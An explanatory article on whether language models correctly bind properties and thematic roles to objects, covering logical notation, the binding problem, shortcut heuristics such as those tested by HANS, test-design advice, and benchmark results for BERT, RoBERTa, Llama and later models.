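# Whether language models recover who did what to whom, and why they attach properties to the wrong object

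## What predicate-argument structure is, and what it would take for a model to recover it

Predicate-argument structure is the part of a sentence's meaning that specifies which property belongs to which object and who did what to whom. A predicate is a word or phrase that describes a property of an object ("red") or a relation between objects ("in front of", "punched"). An argument is an object or person that the predicate applies to. In "there was a red car in front of a blue house", "red" applies to the car, "blue" applies to the house, and "in front of" applies to both, with the car as its first argument and the house as its second. Human readers recover this structure without noticing. It is less obvious that a large language model does, because it is a neural network that learns by predicting words in text, without being given a grammar.

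The car sentence comes from *Learning Semantic Structure through First-Order-Logic Translation* (Chaturvedi and Asher, 2024), which argues that a model is guaranteed to make reasoning errors if it mixes up which object has which property in a premise. That is slightly too strong, because a wrong colour doesn't affect a conclusion about where the car is. But the error is hard to notice, because every word in the wrong version also occurs in the original text.

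### The sentence as a formula

First-order logic is a formal notation that writes the structure out. In it, the car sentence becomes:

∃x∃y(Red(x) ∧ Car(x) ∧ Blue(y) ∧ House(y) ∧ InFrontOf(x, y))

The letters x and y are variables that stand for unnamed objects. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the formula opens with "there is an x and there is a y such that". In English, an indefinite phrase like "a car" usually signals that a sentence needs such a variable, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Logical Representations of Sentence Meaning*. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the whole formula is true only if all five of its pieces are true of the same x and y. Red, Car, Blue and House are all one-place predicates, with no distinction between adjectives and nouns. InFrontOf is a two-place predicate, and the order of its arguments matters. Jurafsky and Martin treat a property as a set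 of objects and a two-place relation as a set of ordered pairs, so the pair (car, house) can belong to InFrontOf while (house, car) does not.

Take the variables away and what remains is Red, Car, Blue, House, InFrontOf, which is little more than a word list. The variables do all the work of keeping things together, and a mistake about the structure shows up as a very small change to the formula:

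| Mistake | Change to the formula | Scene the new formula describes |
|---|---|---|
| Red goes to the house | Red(x) becomes Red(y) | A car of no stated colour in front of a house that is both red and blue |
| The colours trade places | Red(x) becomes Red(y) and Blue(y) becomes Blue(x) | A blue car in front of a red house |
| The relation turns round | InFrontOf(x, y) becomes InFrontOf(y, x) | A blue house in front of a red car |
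| A property goes missing | Red(x) disappears | A car of no stated colour in front of a blue house |
| A property appears from nowhere | Old(x) joins the formula | An old red car in front of a blue house |

In a wrong pairing, the model attaches a predicate from the text to the wrong object in the same text. Losing or inventing a property is a different error. The number of errors depends a little on how we describe them, because variable names are arbitrary. Suppose the text describes a red car in front of a blue house. If a model swaps only the nouns, it produces a red house in front of a blue car. It would produce the same scene by swapping the colours and reversing the relation, so the same mistake can be counted as one swap or two.

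Chaturvedi and Asher define the task with a function μ from formal linguistics, which maps sentences to logical forms. A model recovers the structure if it has learned a procedure whose output matches that of μ. They identify two difficulties, stacked modifiers and distance. In "an old, green dirty car", each adjective has to apply to the variable that "car" introduces, and a model without a general rule for this would need training on most combinations of adjectives. In "the car that was next to the green house was red", a clause separates "red" from "car", and the noun nearest to "red" is "house".

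### Agent and patient

With verbs, the question is who did what to whom. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "the tiger punched the panther". The tiger is the agent, which performs the action, and the panther is the patient, which receives it. Linguists call these thematic roles. The passive version, "the panther was punched by the tiger", puts the panther first and makes it the grammatical subject, but the panther is still the patient. "The panther punched the tiger" keeps the grammar of the original but swaps the roles. So how similar two sentences look is not a reliable guide to whether they describe the same event.

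A sentence about a tiger punching a panther is reversible because either animal is about equally likely to punch the other, so only the grammar shows which one did. In "the ball was kicked by the boy", common sense is enough to tell who did the kicking.

A good meaning representation should come out the same for the active and the passive. Jurafsky and Martin call this requirement canonical form. One way to meet it is to give the event its own variable:

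∃e(Punching(e) ∧ Agent(e, Tiger) ∧ Patient(e, Panther))

(For simplicity, this treats "the tiger" and "the panther" as names.) Swapping the roles only requires exchanging Tiger and Panther. The event variable also lets the formula handle verbs that appear with different numbers of arguments. A first-order predicate takes a fixed number, but in English one can say "I ate" or "I ate a turkey sandwich for lunch at my desk". With an event variable, the sandwich, the lunch and the desk can each be added as a separate part of the formula.

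Role labels are a lighter notation that marks stretches of the sentence itself instead of translating it. The best-known set comes from PropBank, a collection of labeled sentences. Jurafsky and Martin (2023) explain in *Semantic Role Labeling* that nobody has found a clean definition of "agent" that fits all verbs, so PropBank numbers the roles separately for each sense of each verb. ARG0 is generally the agent-like participant and ARG1 the patient-like one. In "Big Fruit Co. increased the price of bananas", the company is ARG0 and the price is ARG1, and both keep their labels in the passive. In "the price of bananas increased 5%", the price is the subject but is still ARG1. Smith (2017), in *Natural Language Processing (CSEP 517)*, reports the criticism that such labels are just "syntax++" because they support little reasoning. PropBank also focuses on verbs, so it suits the tiger example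 better than the red car example.

### How a transformer processes a sentence

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) put it in *Transformers*. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to the vector already there:

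new vector = old vector + update from attention + update from the feedforward network

The vector that a token carries from layer to layer is its residual stream. The feedforward network works on each token separately, and only the attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens it may draw on and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to that token's vector. If the vector at "car" comes to contain the information "red", an attention head moved that information there.

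Denning and colleagues studied BERT and the small version of GPT-2, two older models that come up often in this research. Each has 12 layers with 12 attention heads per layer, and represents each token with 768 numbers. The team also studied a version of Llama 2 with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. All three are much smaller than the models of 2026.

BERT is two-directional, so a token's vector can depend on the tokens before and after it. In GPT-2 and Llama 2, which are one-directional, it can depend only on the token itself and earlier ones. At the word "tiger" in "the tiger was punched by the panther", a one-directional model has processed only "the tiger", so its vector there cannot encode the tiger's role. Denning and colleagues therefore took the one-directional models' sentence vectors from the final full stop.

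Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or a missing one, across a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose, such as answering questions, labelling roles or giving replies that people prefer. Denning and colleagues left out fine-tuned models because they wanted to know what models learn from word prediction alone. Testing a model fine-tuned on role labels would instead show whether it can learn the roles from labelled examples.

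### The binding problem

Suppose a system represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words. If "dog" is (1, 2) and "child" is (3, 1), the two nouns add up to (4, 3) in both "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". The other words are identical, so the two sentences get the same representation and no later step can tell them apart. Keeping the vectors separate in an unordered list has the same problem. Marking each word with its position does distinguish the sentences, and transformers do have information about position. But a word's position alone doesn't determine its role, since the dog also does the biting in "the child was bitten by the dog", where it comes last.

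Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the same problem with fruit. If a network has one feature for each colour and one for each shape, then seeing a red apple and a green pear activates the features for red, green, apple and pear. A green apple and a red pear would activate the same four. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe, and concern about it dates back at least to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. Greff and colleagues define the binding problem more broadly, as the inability of neural networks to dynamically and flexibly combine information that is spread across the network. They also argue that this inability caused the networks of their day to fail to generalize as people do, though they did not measure its effect.

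A mathematical solution was already thirty years old by then. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, splits a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them, and gives each role and each filler its own vector. To bind filler f to role r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r. The result is a grid of products, the tensor product f ⊗ r. The whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

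the dog bit the child = dog ⊗ agent + child ⊗ patient

Let agent be (1, 0) and patient be (0, 1). The sum is then a grid with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), while the grid for "the child bit the dog" has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). The two sentences have different representations, although each is still a plain sum. The method also works when a filler occurs twice. Smolensky's example is the string "aba", which becomes a ⊗ r₁ + b ⊗ r₂ + a ⊗ r₃. Adding the letter vectors alone would give the same total for "aba", "aab" and "baa".

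Multiplying the first grid by the agent vector (1, 0) recovers the agent's filler, (1, 2), which is the dog. Smolensky's shorter *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* gives two conditions for exact recovery: the role vectors must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and each role must have only one filler. If the role vectors are also at right angles, multiplying by the role vector itself is enough. If they overlap, that multiplication mixes in other fillers. For example, with role vectors of length 1 and an overlap of 0.2, multiplying by the agent vector returns the dog plus a fifth of the child. This illustrates how a wrong pairing could arise by degrees, but it isn't evidence that language models go wrong this way.

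The catastrophe in its pure form requires everything to share one set of features, but a transformer has a separate vector for each token. Greff and colleagues count attention-based models among the networks that give objects separate slots. But "red" and "car" are also separate tokens, so something has to connect them. A full tensor product could do this, but binding one vector of 768 numbers to another would take 589,824 multiplications. A scheme that needs less computation adds the same kind of marker, a binding ID, to an object and to its attribute.

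### Four claims that need separate evidence

"The model recovers who did what to whom" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the model answers correctly, for example by naming the tiger when asked who punched whom. Denning and colleagues caution that a correct answer does not show a robust internal encoding of the roles, because shallow heuristics or memorized templates can produce it. A wrong answer does not show that the encoding is missing either, because a model might encode the roles but misunderstand the question, especially if the question uses a word like "agent".

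A second claim is that the model can write out the structure as a formula or as role labels. This is harder to satisfy, because in a formula the model must specify the arguments of every predicate at once, and any property it has made up is visible. However, researchers often fine-tune a model to produce the notation, as Chaturvedi and Asher did. Success then shows that the model can learn to produce the structure, but not whether it had the structure before fine-tuning.

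The third claim is that researchers can read the structure from the model's internal vectors. They usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on those vectors. They run the model on many sentences whose roles they know, collect the vector h at each noun, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for agents and negative for patients. Then they test the probe on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain something correlated with the role, which may not be the role itself. For example, the agent always comes first in simple active sentences, so a probe could score 100% on them by detecting the first noun, but it would get every simple passive wrong.

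Even a probe that works on passive sentences doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. A vector can contain information that doesn't affect anything the model does later. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene by changing a vector in the middle of a run and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. They might swap the part of the vector that seems to mark the tiger as agent with the part that marks the panther as patient, then let the run continue. If the model now answers that the panther threw the punch, and its answers to unrelated questions stay the same, that is good evidence that it relies on the marking. A change of the same size in a random direction is a sensible control, because a large enough change to any vector will alter some answers.

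## Writing test sentences that no shortcut can solve

A model can score well on a test of predicate-argument structure by using a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on many sentences without recovering their structure. Chaturvedi and Asher describe a shortcut that matches each object with the nearest colour word. In "a red car in front of a blue house", the nearest colour word to "car" is "red" and the nearest to "house" is "blue", so the rule gets both colours right.

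In "the car that was next to the green house was red", "green" is six words from "car" and "red" is nine, so the rule makes the car green as well as the house. If we ask whether each object was red and whether it was green, the rule gets both car questions wrong and both house questions right. It therefore scores 50% on this sentence and 100% on the other. It would score 75% on a test with equal numbers of each kind, which could easily be mistaken for a partial understanding of the structure.

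A test sentence is informative only if a shortcut and the sentence's structure lead to different answers, so test writers have to guess the shortcuts first.

### Shortcuts for agent and patient

The simplest shortcut is to guess that the first noun is the agent. This works for "the tiger punched the panther" but fails for the passive, "the panther was punched by the tiger". *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested this shortcut in six languages on models that take images as well as text. In the text-only part, a model reads a sentence about a person in red and a person in blue and picks the one who performs the action. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, got every patient-first sentence right in every language. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B got only four of the 24 English ones right (16.7%). Guessing would give about half, so the model must have been picking the first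 noun most of the time. But it scored 100% on patient-first sentences in Japanese, Turkish and Korean, so it wasn't using the shortcut in every language.

Another shortcut is to ignore grammar and pick the likelier agent. Given "dog", "chewed" and "bone", a model can guess that the dog did the chewing. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests for this shortcut by comparing plausible sentences with implausible ones that have the same syntax, such as one in which a mailman seats a waiter. Its sentences have clauses nested up to six deep. On simple questions about who did what, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 99% on plausible sentences and 95% on implausible ones at the first level of nesting. At the sixth level it scored 81% and 43%, so a test with only short sentences would have missed most of the gap. When the model could reason at length before answering,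 its scores at the sixth level were 95% and 92%.

The plausible and implausible sentences use different nouns and verbs, so some of the gap could come from the wording. Reversible sentences avoid this problem because both versions contain the same words. The likelier-agent rule gives no answer on a reversible sentence, whereas it gives the wrong answer on an implausible one.

A better shortcut is to take the first noun as the agent and swap the roles if the sentence contains "by". This gets every simple active and passive sentence right, so a test made only of those cannot detect it. Denning and colleagues point out a version for pairs of sentences, in which two sentences count as describing the same event if their nouns come in opposite orders and only one of them contains "by". The rule fails on "it was the panther that the tiger punched", which puts the patient first without a "by", and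 on "the tiger by the river punched the panther", where "by" gives a location. This is why Denning and colleagues used twelve constructions in their second experiment.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS around shortcuts in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and decides whether it entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. They suspected three shortcuts:

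| The model assumes that a premise entails | Case where this works | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Any unbroken stretch of it | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
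| Any complete phrase or clause in it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

HANS has 30,000 examples from 30 templates, and in half of them the shortcut being tested gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues trained three models on MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of inference examples, and fine-tuned BERT on it. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test, but on HANS it answered "entailed" almost every time. It therefore scored between 95% and 100% where "entailed" was right, and about 16%, 4% and 16% where each of the three shortcuts failed. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, BERT scored 0%. Its average score on HANS was about 55%, which would have looked like guessing if McCoy and colleagues hadn't separated the cases.

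The word-overlap shortcut is easy to trace to MNLI's training examples. Where the shortcut applies, 2,158 examples support it and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time. About half of the contradicting examples have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a separate rule about "not".

McCoy and colleagues think BERT probably had the information it needed about sentence structure, because earlier work found that it does well at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Training on MNLI did little to teach BERT to use that information for inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS.

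But BERT could still pick up a new shortcut. In one run, they left passives with the answer "entailed" out of the extra training but kept those with the answer "not entailed". BERT's score on the missing kind fell from 100% before the extra training to 0% after it. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) still used HANS to check for the same shortcuts in Llama-2-7B. But a recent model may well have seen the HANS templates in its pretraining text, so a good score is weaker evidence now than it was in 2019.

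### How often ordinary text needs grammar

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) looked beyond MNLI to measure how often word meaning alone shows who did what to whom. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, they took verbs with their subjects and objects from real sentences, scrambled the order and removed the grammatical endings. Participants saw something like "chewed bone dog" and chose the noun doing the action. English speakers were right about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. A small neural network using word vectors reached a median of 87% across collections of text in 30 languages, although the nouns it was given kept their case endings.

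People did best when the subject was animate and the object wasn't ("guys cooked food") and worst when it was the other way round ("shops have owners"). Clauses with two animate nouns, like "Petrarch meets Laura", were also hard, because many of them are reversible. The main English experiments left out clauses with pronouns, though most transitive clauses contain them. Pronouns like "I" and "me" show their role by their form, and including these clauses raises the estimate for English to about 95%.

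Mahowald and colleagues conclude that speakers need grammar to convey who did what in at most 10–15% of sentences. That estimate could be too low for clauses with two full nouns. Someone who guesses still picks the right noun half the time, so an error rate of 11% could mean that participants were guessing on as many as 22% of the clauses. But participants didn't see the rest of the sentence or its context, which would often have helped.

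If word meanings usually show which noun has which role, a model can predict most clauses well without working out the roles from grammar, and doing so helps mainly with the remaining minority. Pretraining therefore probably gives only a weak incentive, on average, to learn structure. Some incentive remains because a few percent of the clauses in a pretraining corpus is still an enormous number, and because word order helps a model predict the next word even when the roles are obvious. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that the same redundancy explains why models trained on scrambled text lose only a few points on many standard tests. They expect such models to do badly where word order matters.

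It also makes ordinary text a bad source of test sentences, because a model with no grammar could get nearly nine in ten of them right.

### Stacked modifiers and long distances

Writing test sentences by hand helps prevent shortcuts and lets researchers control what makes the sentences hard. Chaturvedi and Asher control difficulty through stacked modifiers and distance.

They argue that stacked modifiers call for recursion, meaning a rule that applies to its own output. "An old green dirty car" has the structure [old [green [dirty [car]]]], and two lines are enough to interpret it:

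meaning(adjective + rest) = adjective(x) ∧ meaning(rest)

meaning(noun) = noun(x)

The first line turns "old green dirty car" into Old(x) and a remainder, "green dirty car", to which it applies again. After three rounds only "car" is left, and the result is Old(x) ∧ Green(x) ∧ Dirty(x) ∧ Car(x). The same two lines handle any number of adjectives. Learning each combination separately would be much harder, since ten adjectives make 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples. A simple loop that assigns every adjective to the next noun would also work here, so these phrases need only a mild form of recursion. The nested clauses that Madhusudan and colleagues used are more demanding, because the model has to keep track of several unfinished clauses at once.

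Chaturvedi and Asher call their datasets D(i,j), where i and j are the numbers of properties that the two objects have. D(1,1) has one property per object and 25 templates, which come from five pairs of objects in about five constructions each. An earlier dataset had only five templates, all with the colour right next to its noun, and a model trained on one of them generalized to the others. The new constructions were a response to that. With the colours filled in, the car and house versions show what they do to the nearest-colour rule:

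| Sentence | Colour the rule gives the car |
|---|---|
| The red car was standing in front of a blue house | Red (right) |
| The car that was red was standing in front of a house that was blue | Red (right) |
| Blue was not the colour of the car but of the house | Blue (wrong) |
| Red was the colour of the car in front of the blue house | Blue (wrong) |
| The car that was in front of the blue house was red | Blue (wrong) |

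D(and) uses the same 25 templates with joint questions, such as "Was there a blue car and a red house?" A model can't answer these by checking which words occur, because the right and wrong pairings contain the same words.

The larger sets, D(2,1), D(2,2), D(3,1), D(3,2) and D(3,3), use the five original templates, as in "a clean red glass was placed on a modern dirty white table". Every adjective comes directly before its noun or before another adjective of the same noun, so the rule "give each adjective to the next noun on its right" solves all of these sentences. They test whether a model can apply a simple rule consistently to more material, but they don't rule out the shortcut.

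Chaturvedi and Asher never used sentences that combine the two difficulties, such as "the old car that was next to the small green house was red". They expected these to be too hard for the models they tested, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That is no reason to leave such sentences out of a test of current models.

### A working checklist

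- Use reversible nouns. McCoy and colleagues chose their core vocabulary so that every noun made sense with every verb. For properties, choose objects that could have either one: a car can be red or blue, but a model can guess that the banana is the yellow thing. Keep implausible sentences as a separate set, because even people sometimes assume that "the bone chewed the dog" is a slip and reverse it.

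- Balance the yes and no answers. When Abtahi and Maksud asked whether a Japanese patient-first sentence matched a picture, InternVL3.5-8B said yes to 99.4% of the matches and also to 90.3% of the mismatches. Its accuracy was 54.5%, but with matches alone it would have looked nearly perfect. They also asked each question twice with options A and B exchanged, and averaged the model's preference for the same answer. If that preference is s and the model favours the letter A by b, the two results are s + b and s − b, and the average is s.

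- Cross role with position. Each noun should be agent and patient equally often, and in each role it should come first equally often. With two animals, that takes two actives and two passives, and the first-noun rule gets exactly half of them right. The "by" rule gets all four, so add constructions that break it. For colours, vary which object comes first and whether its own colour or the other one is nearer.

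- Hold out words. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, used an invented verb, "blorked", so that nobody could rely on having seen it before. People and models learned from active sentences which nouns could blork which, then faced passives. In one experiment white things blorked red things, a pattern that fits no known English verb. People did about as well on the passives as on the actives. The models, all under three billion parameters, did worse, and Wilson and Frank conclude that they succeeded only when the nouns suggested a familiar meaning, such as people drinking beverages.

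- Hold out constructions as well. Chaturvedi and Asher fine-tuned models on the window and door templates of D(1,1). The other objects were new at test time, but nearly all the sentence patterns were familiar. Denning and colleagues trained their classifiers on ten constructions and tested them on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs.

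## Asking yes-or-no questions about which object has which property

The most direct way to test whether a model has paired each property with the right object is to ask it. The tester gives the model a short text and asks about every combination of object and property, accepting only a yes or a no. For "the blue car was standing in front of a red house", the four questions are "Was the car blue?", "Was the house red?", "Was the car red?" and "Was the house blue?" The correct answer is yes to the first two and no to the others.

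With two objects and p properties, each belonging to exactly one object, there are 2p questions, and the right answer to half of them is yes. A model that answers yes whenever the property appears in the text therefore scores 50%, as does a model that always answers no. A model that swaps the two objects' properties scores 0%.

If a model wrongly answers yes to "Was the car red?", it has accepted a wrong pairing. A wrong no to "Was the car blue?" is harder to interpret, because the model may have attached blue to the house or lost track of the colour altogether. Asking "Was the house blue?" helps to tell which.

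### The first test and its two wordings

Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, gave this test to six small models. These were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (BERT's design with longer training) and XLNet (a related model that learns to predict words in varying orders). The team fine-tuned them on CoQA, a collection of about 7,000 stories with over 100,000 questions. They then filled five sentence templates with pairs of colours to make 130 one-sentence stories and 520 questions. They also asked a reworded version of each question, such as "Was there a red car?" instead of "Was the car red?", which brought the total to 1,040.

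Chaturvedi and Asher later put the same questions to four larger models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They did not fine-tune these, but simply prompted them with the sentence and the question and let them continue the text. The results for all ten models are below, in percent:

| Model | Correct, "Was the car red?" | Correct, "Was there a red car?" | Said "no", "Was the car red?" | Said "no", "Was there a red car?" |
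|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.0 | 69.4 | 100.0 | 59.8 |
| BERT-large | 95.2 | 77.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 51.0 | 70.0 | 99.0 | 78.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 45.0 |
| XLNet-base | 50.6 | 50.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| XLNet-large | 75.2 | 79.8 | 74.8 | 36.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1 | 92.5 | 52.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 74.2 | 80.2 | 55.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 99.0 | 93.3 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
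| Llama-3-8B | 81.3 | 87.1 | 65.6 | 58.3 |

BERT-base answered no to all 520 questions in the first wording, so its 50% score doesn't show whether it had recovered the structure. RoBERTa-large was nearly perfect in the first wording and scored only a few points lower in the second.

Because half of the right answers are yes, the two columns for each wording also show which kind of error a model made:

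accuracy on "yes" questions = overall accuracy + 50 − percentage of "no"

accuracy on "no" questions = overall accuracy + percentage of "no" − 50

With the second wording, BERT-large accepted 100% of the true pairings but rejected only 54.6% of the false ones. XLNet-large made the opposite error with the first wording, rejecting every false pairing but also about half of the true ones. Accuracy was about the same in these two cases, although only BERT-large accepted false pairings.

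All ten models answered "no" less often with the second wording. This could have been because the two wordings put "car" and "red" in different orders. To check, Chaturvedi and colleagues asked the six small models the ungrammatical question "Was the a red car?", which keeps the new order but replaces "there" with "the". BERT-base went back to answering "no" every time, and BERT-large's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 98.1%. So the word "there" caused most of the change. People may ask "Was there a ...?" more often when the answer is yes, and models could learn this from ordinary text, but neither study tested this.

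Chaturvedi and colleagues treat the two questions as equivalent given the story, but they aren't quite, because a story about a blue car doesn't rule out a second car that is red. They also tested two models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. By their count text-davinci-003 got everything right, but it answered 26 questions of the type "Was there a red car?" with "not necessarily" 14 times and "no" 12 times, which they take as a sign of instability. Since there could be a second car, "not necessarily" is a reasonable answer and arguably more careful than "no", but switching between the two is hard to defend. The ambiguity doesn't excuse BERT-large's "yes" either, because the story doesn't support that answer on either reading.

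text-davinci-002 got 96.7% of the 1,040 questions right. All 34 of its errors were on questions whose answer was yes, and 32 of them were in the second wording, so "there" pushed it towards no. In many of these cases an extra space in the prompt was enough to reverse the answer.

### A repair that worked for a different problem

More broadly, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the six small models' answers often didn't depend on the part of the story that supported them. Suppose a story reads "Alan works in an office. He goes to a nearby park after work", and the question is where Alan goes after work. The team deleted the second sentence but left the word "park" at the end, so that a model could still pick it as an answer. A model that relies on the deleted sentence should now answer "unknown". On CoQA, the models still gave the original answer about half the time.

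The team then trained the models on both kinds of story, with the usual answer for complete stories and "unknown" for those with the deletion. This "intervention-based training" cut the share of original answers from about 50% to between 5% and 6.4%, with little loss on complete stories. It worked less well for BERT-large when the team put the answer words into a full but irrelevant sentence instead of leaving them bare. BERT-large then still gave the original answer 33% of the time, compared with 46% before the training, while RoBERTa-large gave it about 6% of the time. BERT had probably learned in part to spot the stray words at the end.

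The training didn't help with contradictions. When the team rewrote passages to change the answer to a yes-or-no question, accuracy on CoQA fell by about 20 points with or without the new training. They report that the training didn't fix the pairing of properties with objects either. This is unsurprising, because it teaches a model to notice when information is missing. The car sentence contains all the information needed, and the model has to work out how the words fit together.

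### Fine-tuning on the questions themselves

A more obvious repair is to train the models on questions about properties. Chaturvedi and Asher took the BERT and RoBERTa models that already had CoQA training and fine-tuned them further on the window and door sentences of D(1,1), the set with one property per object. They used only the first wording. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after that extra training:

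| Model | D(1,1) | D(and), joint questions | D(3,3), three properties per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 56.8 → 99.1 | 50.1 → 50.0 | 54.2 → 51.3 |
| BERT-large | 72.2 → 99.8 | 58.4 → 52.1 | 69.4 → 50.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 57.0 → 99.7 | 50.0 → 50.6 | 65.5 → 54.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 → 99.0 | 63.5 → 50.7 | 88.2 → 50.0 |

Fine-tuning looks completely successful on D(1,1), but RoBERTa-large fell from 88.2% to 50.0% on D(3,3), the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every question. Grammar can't explain the drop, because D(1,1) contains much more awkward constructions than D(3,3). The new factor is the number of adjectives. Chaturvedi and Asher conclude that the models overfitted, learning patterns specific to the training sentences.

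The joint questions of D(and) make this conclusion hard to avoid, because they use sentences from the same templates as D(1,1). The fine-tuned RoBERTa-large answered separate questions about whether the car was blue and whether the house was red almost without error, but it was at chance when one question covered both. A model that had recovered the structure and could use it freely should have answered the joint questions too. An inability to handle "and" could explain part of the failure, but not why RoBERTa-large did better on joint questions before the extra training than after it.

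### How many sentences are entirely right

An accuracy of 87% on single questions doesn't show how many sentences a model got entirely right. Structure accuracy measures this by counting a sentence as correct only if the model answers all of its questions correctly. Each sentence has 4 questions in D(1,1) and 12 in D(3,3). Guessing would give 50% accuracy on single questions, but a structure accuracy of about 6% on D(1,1) and 0.02% on D(3,3).

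Chaturvedi and Asher counted structure accuracy separately for each wording when they prompted the four larger models. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | D(1,1), "Was the car red?" | D(1,1), "Was there a red car?" | D(3,3), first wording | D(3,3), second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 | 39.6 | 61.8 | 35.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.9 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 9.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 72.2 | 53.1 | 56.0 | 43.2 |
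| Llama-3-8B | 64.4 | 48.7 | 24.6 | 17.1 |

The second wording was harder for all four models on both sets. The largest gap was on D(2,2), where Llama-2-13B got 81.5% of sentences entirely right in the first wording and 27.7% in the second. Joint questions reversed the effect for two models. Llama-2-13B's structure accuracy rose from 51.8% in the first wording to 84.5% in the second, and Mistral-7B's rose from 39.1% to 61.5%. A tester's verdict on a model could therefore depend heavily on which wording they use.

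Chaturvedi and Asher conclude that their models handled long distances between a property and its object. This is true of the fine-tuned encoders (BERT and RoBERTa), at least in constructions they had trained on, but it seems too strong for the prompted models. The best of those, Llama-2-13B, got an average of 62.6% of D(1,1) sentences entirely right across the two wordings. Including examples in the prompt didn't improve the models' accuracy.

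More adjectives didn't always make the task harder. With both wordings averaged, Mistral-7B got 48.5% of D(3,3) sentences entirely right but only 20.2% of D(3,1) sentences, even though D(3,1) has eight questions per sentence instead of twelve. Both Llama-2 models also did worse on D(3,1), while Llama-3-8B did slightly better. An uneven split of adjectives seems to make the task harder in itself. Models may tend to spread adjectives across both objects. If so, most of their errors would involve giving the second object some of the first one's properties.

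### Whether errors bunch together

If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent of each other, it gets all k questions about a sentence right with probability p to the power k. Mistral-7B answered 87.2% of the D(1,1) questions correctly over both wordings:

0.872⁴ ≈ 0.58

It got 59.0% of the sentences entirely right, so its errors were spread about as independence predicts. On D(3,3) it answered 89.3% of the questions correctly:

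0.893¹² ≈ 0.26

Here the model got 48.5% of the sentences entirely right, nearly twice the prediction, so its errors must have been clustered in some of the sentences.

Part of this bunching comes from averaging two wordings of unequal difficulty. With the first wording, Mistral-7B answered 96.1% of the D(3,3) questions correctly, which predicts a structure accuracy of 62%. The actual figure was 61.8%, so there was no sign of bunching. With the second wording, it answered 82.4% correctly, which predicts 10%, but the actual figure was 35.3%. It made about 2.1 errors per sentence on average, but more than a third of the sentences had none, so the rest averaged about 3.3. Some feature of the sentences with errors, perhaps the template or a particular adjective, must have made the second wording much harder.

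Errors can also be spread more evenly across sentences than if they were independent. Llama-2-13B answered 88.9% of the D(2,2) questions correctly in the second wording. With eight questions per sentence, independent errors would give a structure accuracy of 39%, but the model's was only 27.7%. Most of the sentences it failed on had just one error.

Structure accuracy is at most p, which it reaches if every sentence with an error has every answer wrong. It is at least 1 − k(1 − p), which it reaches if no sentence has more than one error, or zero if that expression is negative. For Mistral-7B on D(1,1), the limits are 87.2% and 48.8%. That range is too wide to use question accuracy in place of structure accuracy, and it widens as the number of questions per sentence grows.

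### Newer models

When a short text states a few facts plainly, current large models can reliably say which fact belongs to which object or person. The scores above are out of date, and even in 2022 text-davinci-003 made no errors on the 1,040 basic questions.

BIG-Bench Hard, a wider set of 23 reasoning tasks from 2022, included one that asked for the colours of objects. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the best models were scoring above 90% on the whole set, so it too no longer separated them. They replaced every task with a harder one. In the new colour task, a model has to track a large collection of objects whose properties change over several rounds. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, got 56.5% of these questions right. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 got none right, and no other model in the comparison got above 1.5%.

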